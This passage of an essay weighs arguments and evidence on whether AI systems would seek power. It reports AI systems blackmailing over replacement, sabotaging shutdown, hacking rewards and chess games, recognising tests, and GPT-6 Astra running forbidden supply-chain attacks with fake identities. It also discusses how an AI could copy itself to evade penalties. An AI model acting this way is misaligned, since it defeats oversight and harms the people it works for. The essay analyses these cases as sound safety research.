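With nine harmless states, the original result is exactly reversed, even though the robot can do just as much in the outside world as before. Thorstad argues that a defender of the result has two bad options. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could remove the threat by telling their agents about Dreamland. The other is to say that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and would value them about equally. This is more plausible, but it means giving up the method of counting states that produced the original figure of three-quarters.

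Defenders of the theorem can still say that differences between real-world outcomes matter in a way that differences between sheep don't. An agent that proves mathematical theorems has reason to care whether it proves ten or ten thousand, and it can't prove any in Dreamland. This is a good reply, but it relies on knowing something about the agent's goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

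Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged rewards are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on those it would have if someone shuffled them. He imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that does not show how likely he is to rob her with the values he has. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the great majority of rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

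This is the most damaging of the three objections, because it applies to any argument that counts possible goals. The number of goals that would lead to takeover matters only if training is about as likely to produce one goal as another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others in practice, and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. But Thorstad's upbringing gave him decent values through a process that has worked on billions of people, while AI training has a much shorter record. Developers also can't set a system's goals by hand, as Scher and colleagues argue. Thorstad's objection therefore removes a reason to expect bad goals, but it doesn't show that training produces good ones.

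His conclusion about governance is fairly modest. To show how seriously policymakers and donors take existential risk from AI, he cites the British government's 2023 international summit, more than $600 million in funding for the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed. He argues that this level of concern needs an equally strong argument, and that his criticisms make finding one more urgent. He doesn't claim that AI is safe or say which policies a weaker argument could justify.

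### Gallow and Tarsney

Other philosophers have tested instrumental convergence without Turner's model. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask how an AI would choose if its desires were selected at random. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he doubts that training would leave an AI's desires so unpredictable, but assumes it would to see what follows.

Gallow finds that such an agent has some biases. It tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, and, as Bostrom predicted, it tends to avoid having its desires changed. But Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that the agent is more likely to make a choice than it would be by chance. He writes that the agent is "somewhat more likely" not to want its desires changed. He also finds some tendency to keep options open, according to Thorstad, but argues that disempowering people could close options, since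 it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without trying to preserve its goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that Gallow deals mostly with single decisions, while dangerous plans would involve a series of them. An agent gains resources early because it can use them later, and a model of a single choice largely leaves this out. Bales and colleagues object that Gallow's negative results, like the arguments he criticises, rest on the assumption that an AI's desires are random.

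Tarsney is more favourable to premise A. He models a series of choices as a branching tree that ends in outcomes. An agent's position on the tree gives it access to a set of lotteries, which are ways of spreading probability over the outcomes. The larger the set, the more power the agent has. He assumes that nobody knows what the agent wants, except that it wants something.

If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually fits this description, because an agent that stays on could always do nothing, and the result would be the same as if it were gone. Money, energy and computing power roughly fit it too.

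Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one kind of power often means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent would choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one would take the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome would take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

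The difficulty is smaller when an agent can get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, because that position is close to the best available for any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts much more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one in a world like the present, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

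### Trade and law

Thorstad's monthly pay suggests another weakness in the argument: an agent that needs resources can earn, buy or ask for them. If its users agree, this isn't power-seeking. Trade can also serve the agent better than theft, because theft makes enemies and may get the agent switched off, while a trading partner keeps producing things to trade. Tarsney notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any other's choice, each of them has the power to decide the toppings.

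Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states. States seek power, but they don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want some power, but not so much that it would seek human extinction.

Trade and law work best between parties that need or fear each other. States have often conquered neighbours who were too weak to resist. An AI system that depends on people to run power stations and make chips has good reason to cooperate with them. A superintelligence that could do this work itself, and that no court could punish, would have much less reason to cooperate. Its restraint would depend on whether it cared about people. The comparison with trade is therefore more reassuring about the next generation of systems than about superintelligence.

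### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds AI systems, makes a similar complaint about theory. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that the most pessimistic people mistake a vague conceptual argument about incentives for definitive proof. He thinks their argument hides assumptions, especially that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In his account, models are psychologically much more complicated and pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

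Amodei still accepts a serious risk. Models are unpredictable and develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and he thinks some of that behaviour could become coherent, persistent and destructive. For example, a model might imitate science-fiction stories in which AIs rebel, or take a moral idea to a terrible extreme. He thinks people can worry about this without predicting exactly how it would happen or claiming that it must. His company has a commercial interest in continuing to build AI, so his rejection of the stronger argument should be treated with some caution, although the risk he does admit is also inconvenient for a company that sells AI.

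His version of the danger doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's criticisms don't apply to it. It is also less definite. Instrumental convergence would explain why very different systems might all go wrong in the same way, but if the danger comes from odd behaviour, some systems might be dangerous and others built by similar methods might not be.

### The defenders' best replies

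Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer the objection that a real AI might not pursue a single coherent goal, but might instead act on many competing habits built up in training, each triggered by different situations. They argue that a system that could do all kinds of intellectual work would have to be able to plan, and a planner can see that resources are useful. Even an AI without explicit plans might have picked up habits of gaining power if those habits had helped it succeed in training. People aren't perfectly consistent either, yet Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. This contradicts Thorstad's more generous view of human beings.

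Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also respond to Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. As they summarise it, extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than moderate power, and seeking it has drawbacks. They reply that this depends on the goal. An agent that wants to have fun tonight wouldn't need to control a planet, but one that wants to maximise pleasure everywhere and for all time could always use more resources. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals. They add that the drawbacks would be small for an AI so far ahead of people that it could easily take over.

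This reply supports premise A only for open-ended goals, and fetching one cup of coffee isn't open-ended. A defender might say that the robot would keep checking that it had delivered the coffee, but then the trouble comes from both the errand and an excessive desire for certainty. The reply also assumes that the AI could easily overpower humanity, which may be true of a superintelligence but isn't true of current systems.

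Another reply doesn't depend on counting goals. As Thorstad explains, Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better when nobody presses it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result, not about whether it has interfered with the button. The theorem doesn't assume that goals are random, so the Dreamland and old lady objections don't apply to it. But developers might be able to build an agent that does care about interfering, and so leaves the button alone even when it would prefer that nobody press it. The theorem identifies what developers would have to change, but it doesn't prove that they can't change it.

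Perhaps the most important reply is that premise A is stronger than it needs to be to justify worry. Tarsney observes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know whether such an agent would seek power when it had little chance of success and failure would be very bad for it, but no existing theorem settles this.

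### How much of premise A survives?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the argument but claim only that it is credible. They don't think anyone has established it yet, and they expect that doing so would take extensive empirical evidence. Bales and colleagues likewise advise readers to treat such arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

The theory does support a conditional claim. Suppose an AI system makes long-term plans, has an open-ended goal, and cares little about people or about obeying them. If it could gain near-absolute power with little effort or risk, it would probably try to, even if its goal sounded harmless. Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney give no strong reason to doubt this. They question how many real systems would meet these conditions.

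Theory alone can't settle whether AI systems would seek power, because that depends on what training produces. Developers don't choose goals at random, so the share of possible goals that would lead to takeover is a poor guide to how likely takeover is. But developers also can't reliably check what goals a system has learned, so their good intentions don't guarantee a good result. Bales and colleagues also point out that someone might deliberately give an AI the goal of seeking power, in which case the risk wouldn't depend on instrumental convergence.

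The conditional claim barely applies to today's systems, which are far from having absolute power. It would apply to their near successors only if they could escape the laws, rivals and dependence on people that make cooperation worthwhile. It is most convincing for a superintelligence, which might escape all of these restraints at once. Even then, theorists have not shown that a system with a harmless goal would seek power, only that it could.

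An advocate of a halt can weaken premise A to the claim that a sufficiently capable system built with present methods might seek power to a catastrophic degree, and that nobody can yet rule this out. This claim is much easier to defend, but it does not imply that disaster is the expected result. How strongly it supports a halt depends on how likely disaster is, and estimating that requires evidence about the systems developers train.

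## Do limited tasks and careful users keep AI systems safe?

Users who give a capable AI system limited tasks and watch it closely might be able to prevent it from seeking power. An advocate of a halt has to deny this, because premise B is that no amount of care would be enough. Jason Crawford disputed that premise in July 2023. He put AI at level 2 to 3 on the four-level scale he had published a month earlier, meaning that a trained professional could use it safely and perhaps a prudent amateur could too.

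### Crawford's case against level 1

Crawford thinks many of the usual reassurances about AI are too weak. He rejects the claim that AI is safe because it has no will of its own, since bridges collapse and stock markets crash without one. He also accepts that AI systems already hack their rewards. For example, one agent was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead.

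Human agents also cheat the people they work for. Some lawyers overbill and some doctors prescribe unnecessary procedures, but they don't try to take over the world. Crawford asked why anyone should expect an AI's misconduct to go so much further, and in 2023 he found little evidence that it would. Carlsmith, for instance, had taken an OpenAI experiment as a sign that AI systems learn to gather resources. Over tens of millions of games of hide-and-seek between AI agents, the hiders learned to lock up every box and ramp before the seekers could use them. Crawford pointed out that the hiders had left the ramps alone until the seekers learned to climb them, though he admitted that a more intelligent agent might think further ahead.

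His survey of the evidence is out of date because researchers have since tested far more capable systems, but his main argument doesn't depend on that evidence. He agrees that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, but he doesn't think every plan for fetching coffee must therefore include self-defence. The only thing he could think of that would make a harmless goal dangerous was extreme optimisation pressure, a drive to improve the result even when the gain is tiny and the sacrifice is large.

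Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to keep one button pressed. The AI might build a fortress around the button, then use up the energy of a star to make success very slightly more likely. Crawford replied that nobody would make money from such a machine. Businesses want systems that take return on investment into account, and using up a star for such a tiny improvement would be a terrible return. Even a real paperclip factory would be run for profit, so it wouldn't flood the market with paperclips.

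### The AI that makes 32 paperclips

Bostrom used another example to show that a limited goal is not enough to make an AI safe. Someone tells an AI to make just 32 paperclips. It makes them, but it can't be completely certain that every clip meets the specification, so it checks. Each further check would make it slightly more certain. If it has nothing better to do, it keeps checking forever and acquiring resources for more checks.

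Some invented figures show how a cost would change this. Suppose the AI's work has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a mistake, and each check cuts the remaining chance to a tenth of what it was. After n checks, the probability that the batch is right is:

P(n) = 1 − 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ

If the AI cares only about P(n), another check always helps, because P(n) gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. Now suppose that a correct batch is worth $10 and that each check costs one cent. An AI that weighs cost against benefit would try to maximise this amount, in dollars:

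10 × P(n) − 0.01 × n

| Check | Chance of a mistake afterwards | Value of the improvement | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000 | 9 cents | +8 cents |
| Second | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 cents | −0.1 cents |
| Third | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 cents | −0.91 cents |

Without the cost term, the AI makes all three checks and keeps going. With it, the AI stops after the first. Even if a correct batch were worth $1 million, the AI would stop after only six checks. So the AI stops because of the cost term, not because the number of paperclips is small. This supports Crawford's argument, provided the cost term covers everything the AI's owner cares about.

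### Ways round the cost term

When Crawford posted his essay on LessWrong, a commenter described how a penalty for effort could fail. The commenter imagined a "lazy" AI, for which every thought and action is slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't build a fortress around its paperclips, because that would be too much work. But it could rent a server, copy itself there and delete the code that made it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to make the 32 paperclips ever more certain.

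In the example above, the lazy AI has little to gain from making a copy. After its one check, the chance of a mistake is only 1 in 1,000, and removing that chance completely would be worth one cent. So it would make the copy only if doing so cost less than a cent. But it counts only its own effort, not the copy's electricity bill or any harm the copy does, and starting a copy might take very little effort. If the cost term included everything the copy spent, making one would cost far more than the cent it could gain.

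Crawford had considered a similar objection, in which a mildly motivated AI creates a strongly motivated helper. He dismissed it as speculation on top of speculation. Since then, it has become ordinary for AI systems to delegate work to one another. In March 2026, Crawford described an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding software, in which some agents planned the work on a new web browser and others carried it out. It is still speculative that an AI would make a copy without the restraint its developers had given it.

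Zvi Mowshowitz made a broader objection in his comments on Crawford's draft. He compared the AI to a student in an important exam who checks the answers a sixth time because there is still time left. If nobody gives the AI a reason to stop, it might make 32,000 paperclips to be sure that 32 are good. He agreed that a limited goal with penalties for costs and side effects could work, but he expected the AI to look for ways around the penalties. For example, if the penalty applied only to net spending and the AI could earn two cents for every cent it spent, spending more would improve its score and the penalty would no longer limit its spending. An AI with enough power might also change the rules that decide its reward.

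Mowshowitz expected this problem to grow with capability, because a more capable system would find more loopholes and gain more from using them. This is a good reason not to rely on a single penalty, but it doesn't establish premise B. Many loopholes would only cause waste, such as a large bill for pointless checks, and a careful user who noticed the bill could close the loophole. The danger is much greater if the AI can hide the bill or stop anyone from interfering, but that takes abilities far beyond those needed to make paperclips.

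### Pressure from inside the system

Crawford advised people to avoid putting extreme optimisation pressure on any AI. The LessWrong commenter replied that in the dangerous case the AI itself applies the pressure. An employer can ask for a short, non-urgent report, and an obsessive employee may still work all night and read everyone's private emails to improve it. Similarly, a user might give an AI a small task while the AI pursues a larger goal it picked up in training.

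Crawford had also found it absurd that an AI would need to be ever more certain about a button. The commenter answered that someone who has eaten 40,000 meals still wants another. An AI could still have desires that look pointless to people.

This objection also applies to the paperclip calculation. Developers can't set a modern AI system's goals by hand, so they can't just add a penalty for using resources. They can reward the system for being economical, but it might learn only to appear economical when someone is checking.

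The commenter agreed that nobody has an economic incentive to build an AI that kills everyone, but argued that companies do have an incentive to build one that has aims for the future and can find unconventional ways to achieve them, because only such an AI could found a company or run a research programme. Power-seeking might be an unwanted by-product of building such an AI. Crawford accepts similar reasoning about bridges, which sometimes collapse although no engineer wants them to.

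Another reader suggested telling the AI to warn its user before doing anything surprising, including anything that would unexpectedly increase its own power. A third replied that the AI would need a good understanding of the world to follow this instruction, and that it might learn to escape control before it had one. Today's language models can probably predict what would surprise a user. It is less clear whether a much more capable system would still follow the instruction when doing so interfered with its goals.

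So a limited task doesn't make an AI safe if the AI has other goals. But careful people might still be able to build a safe one. The LessWrong commenter listed several possible solutions, such as an AI that wants to follow human norms, or one that uses only methods a fully informed supervisor would approve of. The commenter complained that nobody had a solid technical plan for building such an AI and that a plan might not be ready in time, which is a weaker claim than premise B.

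Mowshowitz did defend something close to premise B. Crawford had suggested they might at least agree that a very cautious professional who carefully balanced the system's incentives would probably be fine, and that a reckless fool who put a superintelligent agent under extreme pressure might cause a disaster. Between these extremes, Crawford thought dangerous power-seeking was possible but did not expect it in most normal use.

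Mowshowitz doubted that even a cautious professional would succeed, since he expected every user of an AGI built with current methods to fail. He allowed that this forecast might be wrong, because an AGI might turn out to have common sense, an aversion to risk, or restraining habits like people's. He gave each of these some chance, but expected further problems to follow.

Even if careful use is safe, the problem of less careful developers remains. Mowshowitz feared that systems that seek power would soon make those that don't irrelevant, giving owners a reason to let their systems seek it. The LessWrong commenter expected human extinction even if AI reached level 2 or 3. Crawford replied to Mowshowitz that, for now, he was mainly asking whether a prudent professional could use AI safely. Someone can agree with him that this is possible and still think the danger is extreme.

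### Proving reliable in lesser tasks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less than Crawford on the good sense of users and developers, and more on how organisations adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that a system must prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

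They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then switch it off and have it redesigned, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Developers have been similarly cautious with self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could move them to more realistic conditions.

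Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They want to stop capable systems from gaining too much power, an approach that doesn't require anyone to trust the systems completely. Their methods include giving an AI access only to what its task requires, stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and making its actions reversible. People would monitor the system and intervene when necessary, with help from simpler and more reliable AI systems. They wouldn't approve every step, because a person doing that would soon be approving everything without looking.

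This answers premise B better than Crawford does in one respect, because it doesn't require the AI to have sensible goals. A system that has the goal of taking over can do little without access to anything that would help. But a system with access to nothing is also of little use, so its owners have a reason to keep giving it more access.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also counts against their argument. The company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex AI where safety matters. But hospitals had adopted this tool, and its good test results were a poor guide to how it would perform on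 their patients. People found the fault by observing the tool's failures, which might not be possible if the failure were an AI takeover.

### When rivals take more risks

Gradual deployment depends on owners who are willing to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers did in the 19th century. They think regulation ends such races by making companies pay for the harm they cause, and that careless companies often do worse in the market too. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety results. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its poor attitude to safety, and the company had to sell it.

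Car crashes are easy to see and to blame on a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media has gone differently. Researchers still disagree about how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, regulators have been slow to act, and competition from TikTok has pushed other companies to use such algorithms more. An AI system that gradually gained influence might resemble social media more than a car, because people might not notice the harm until it was hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have strong reasons to deploy systems before they are reliable.

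Some people worry less about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it, because they think its risks come mainly from deployment. But new systems can do harm before any customer uses them. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models from both companies escaped internal testing and hacked other companies.

Chris Painter, who works on preparing for AGI, described the competitive pressure on developers in a post that Crawford reproduced in February 2026. An American company that stopped development, or even adopted costly safeguards, would have reason to think a less cautious rival would carry on and benefit. This is an argument for rules that bind every developer. Narayanan and Kapoor also support regulation, but think it should mostly cover how people use AI, not how companies develop it.

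### Systems that recognise a test

The robot that steals paperclips fails an early test because it doesn't understand what its owner wants, or doesn't act on that understanding. Carlsmith warned that a more capable system might understand but wait to seek power until doing so was worth the risk. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. If it happened, promoting systems through a series of lesser tasks would remove the clumsy ones but not the deceptive ones.

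Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers should address before and after release. They think developers have the advantage of being able to examine the inside of a system, use other AI systems to detect deception, and keep further safeguards in place in case they miss something.

But testing has already become difficult. In early 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card that Crawford quotes, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model wrote so often that it was being evaluated that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way and declined to give a formal assessment.

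A model can recognise a test without intending to deceive anyone. But if it can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Its record in real work is better evidence, because there it has less reason to think it is being tested. Even a long record can't show what the model would do with far more power than it has ever had.

The other safeguards, such as limits on access, don't depend on the system's intentions, but they will hold only if people can keep up with the system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep up, because they don't think AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for instance, that it won't be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on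 LessWrong, disputes both predictions. Persuasion is especially important because a system that could persuade its supervisors to remove the safeguards wouldn't need to break through them.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and say they don't know what will come after the advanced AI they discuss. Their reply to premise B therefore covers only today's systems and their near successors. If AI became far more capable than people with AI assistance, their main reason for thinking that people could control it would no longer apply.

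### Later statements by Crawford, Narayanan and Kapoor

By March 2026 Crawford was running three or four coding agents at once, which he compared to clever engineers just out of college. When he suggested writing a specification before starting on an app, Claude Code replied that this sounded like too much process. The app worked well at first but then developed bugs, and Crawford discovered that the agent hadn't written any automated tests. He taught it better habits and was delighted with the results, but he thought he could do this only because he had spent almost twenty years in the technology industry. In Crawford's terms, this is closer to level 2 than level 3, though the worst outcome was only a faulty app. He also expected that within about a year, teams of agents would build complete apps for clients who had only a vague idea of what they needed. Making apps would then no longer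 require a skilled supervisor.

In 2023 Crawford had argued against the danger of power-seeking AI, calling it no more than a thought experiment, but he gave it more weight in later posts. In a paper from early 2026, Anthropic suggested that failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Crawford agreed that people had underrated such accidents, but he didn't think this made the pursuit of a wrong goal any less worrying. He wrote that as developers made AI more coherent, it would become more able to "optimize the wrong goal". He did not withdraw his rating of level 2 to 3 in these posts.

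Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their conclusion but updated their account of what agents can do. In 2025 they called the gap between capability and reliability a major barrier to useful agents. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues criticized Google for not releasing enough information for anyone to check this. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. They also noted that the agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, after which Google's team added safeguards and started again. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of correction, and it was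 easy to make here because nothing important depended on the earlier run.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that some readers moved towards the view that AI is a normal technology merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same standard, one impressive agent shouldn't make people abandon that view.

In another essay that month, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted much of their argument about jobs but not their argument about safety. They said their argument from slow adoption doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. To deal with misuse, they want stronger defences throughout society. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, since it could do harm without anyone first trusting it with important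 work.

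## Do today's systems seek power in tests, and could they take it?

To take over, an AI system would need both to try and to be able to succeed. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, call the tendency to attempt an act "propensity" and the ability to perform it "capability". A system might have one without the other. For example, it might try to stop its operators from switching it off but not know which commands to use, or it might know the commands but use them only when told to. Researchers usually test for propensity and capability separately.

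### The evidence in 2023

In July 2023, Crawford found little research on power-seeking in AI systems. His review covered Turner's theorem, the hide-and-seek agents that locked up boxes and ramps, and two sets of tests on language models.

The first came from a 2022 Anthropic paper, in which researchers used language models to help write test questions. Some questions asked whether a model wanted power, wealth or survival. One asked it to choose between getting extremely rich and serving the greater good, and another asked whether it would accept a new core goal in place of its old one. The researchers claimed to be the first to reveal that such desires were "an important, emerging problem in current models". Crawford disagreed. A model that has learned mostly from human writing may well say it wants money or wants to survive, but that doesn't show it would secretly work towards these things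 while doing another job.

The second was a test of GPT-4 before its release, in which the Alignment Research Center found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But in a famous episode from GPT-4's testing, the model reportedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do. OpenAI never published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

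This was the evidence behind Crawford's conclusion that power-seeking AI was only a thought experiment. That was fair in 2023, but within two years researchers had seen some of the predicted behavior in models.

### Blackmail and shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers had models act as an AI assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learned from emails that the company planned to replace it and that an executive involved in the decision was having an affair. Models sometimes tried to blackmail the executive.

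In one version, the researchers gave the assistant no explicit goal, and its only conflict with the company was the threat of replacement. They told it that the new system had exactly the same goals and would perform better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. This is an odd result for the theory of instrumental convergence, because a robot that cares only about fetching coffee should accept being replaced by one that will fetch more.

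In their written reasoning, some models argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others questioned whether the new system really had the same priorities. A few simply wrote that "self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of some desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

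Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a simpler experiment, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems, sometimes even when the instructions had warned of a shutdown and told it to comply. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted less often.

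### When the instructions are clear

According to a summary by BlueDot, which organises AI safety projects, researchers at Google DeepMind argued soon afterwards that ambiguous instructions explained Palisade's results better than self-preservation did. The models had been told to finish the maths problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, but not which mattered more.

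The Google team built its own version of the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions. The table shows how often the model accepted the shutdown immediately.

| Conditions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice comes during the task, without advance warning | 7% |
| Instructions warn that a shutdown may come and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing the shutdown matters more than anything else | 100% |
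| As above, but the model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown notice comes only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

The first figure makes the model's behavior look worse than it was, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model often just tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

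The last two rows are the best evidence against a strong survival drive. If Gemini had wanted above all to survive, it should have resisted more when it faced being wiped, and it should have resisted a shutdown after the task as much as one before it. It did neither. With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

A perfect score in 1,000 runs doesn't prove that the model would always comply. If it failed at random with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

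(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 3 in 1,000. The exact wording of the instructions matters too. Palisade tried clearer instructions of its own and still found some resistance, and the Google team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own.

Gemini may not have believed that the shutdown was real. In the runs where it didn't comply, its written reasoning mentioned that the notice might be part of the challenge 33 per cent of the time when it had no warning and 89 per cent of the time when it had been warned. One of the Google researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that picking up the key will end the game may well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

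A Palisade researcher later wrote that both sides agreed on the main point, that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. The researcher added that Palisade had never claimed to find a general wish to survive. The two sides still disagree about how reassuring this is.

One critic of the Google analysis argued that a drive to complete the task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. The coffee robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either, and an AI that concluded during each task that it had to stay on would behave much like one that always wanted to survive. A member of the Google team replied that an AI whose goals come from its instructions is much less frightening than one with a long-term goal of its own, because people can instruct it to put obeying them first. The critic doubted that this would be enough, because many harmful actions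 might help with a task and nobody can list them all in advance. The Google team agreed that its clearer wording was not a general solution.

### Lessons from the chimpanzees

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, make a broader criticism. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every sign made by his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One 16-sign "sentence" was just Nim repeatedly asking for an orange.

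Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk the same mistakes: relying on anecdotes, leaving out comparison conditions, not saying what would count as evidence, and describing behaviour in words that assume intentions. For example, one study reported that AI models often cheated at chess by hacking the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, but the figure for DeepSeek's R1 was only 8 per cent. The study also counted unexpected moves as possible hacking, though they may just be bad moves.

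Some critics suggest checking the conclusions drawn from shutdown experiments by replacing the shutdown with something less sinister. Suppose researchers told a model to recommend one dessert, then told it that another was better, and it wavered between them. Nobody would call that a danger to humanity, and these critics think a model that wavers between finishing its maths and shutting down is in much the same position.

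Summerfield and colleagues make a similar criticism of Anthropic's blackmail study, and compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore showed that models could produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

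Their criticism is strongest against treating a rate from a staged scenario as a forecast, and weaker against the claim that such behaviour is possible, since one well-documented case can establish that. Some of the experiments also include the comparisons the critics ask for. Anthropic's version without a conflict of goals made the blackmail harder to explain as loyalty to an assigned goal, and the Google team's variations made a survival drive a less likely explanation. The comparison with an actor is also limited, because an AI agent playing a criminal can commit a real crime if it has access to a real computer network.

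Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the danger. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its task

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, AISI gave it a security test inside a simulation. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. The results, published in September 2026, compared Astra with two older models and covered runs with different instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra attacked software outside the limits of the test. In 29.2 per cent of runs it completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people use or build on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 never did.

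Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. No real systems were involved.

A model may complete more attacks because it attempts more of them or because it is better at finishing them. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in forbidden attack activities in general more often than the older models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

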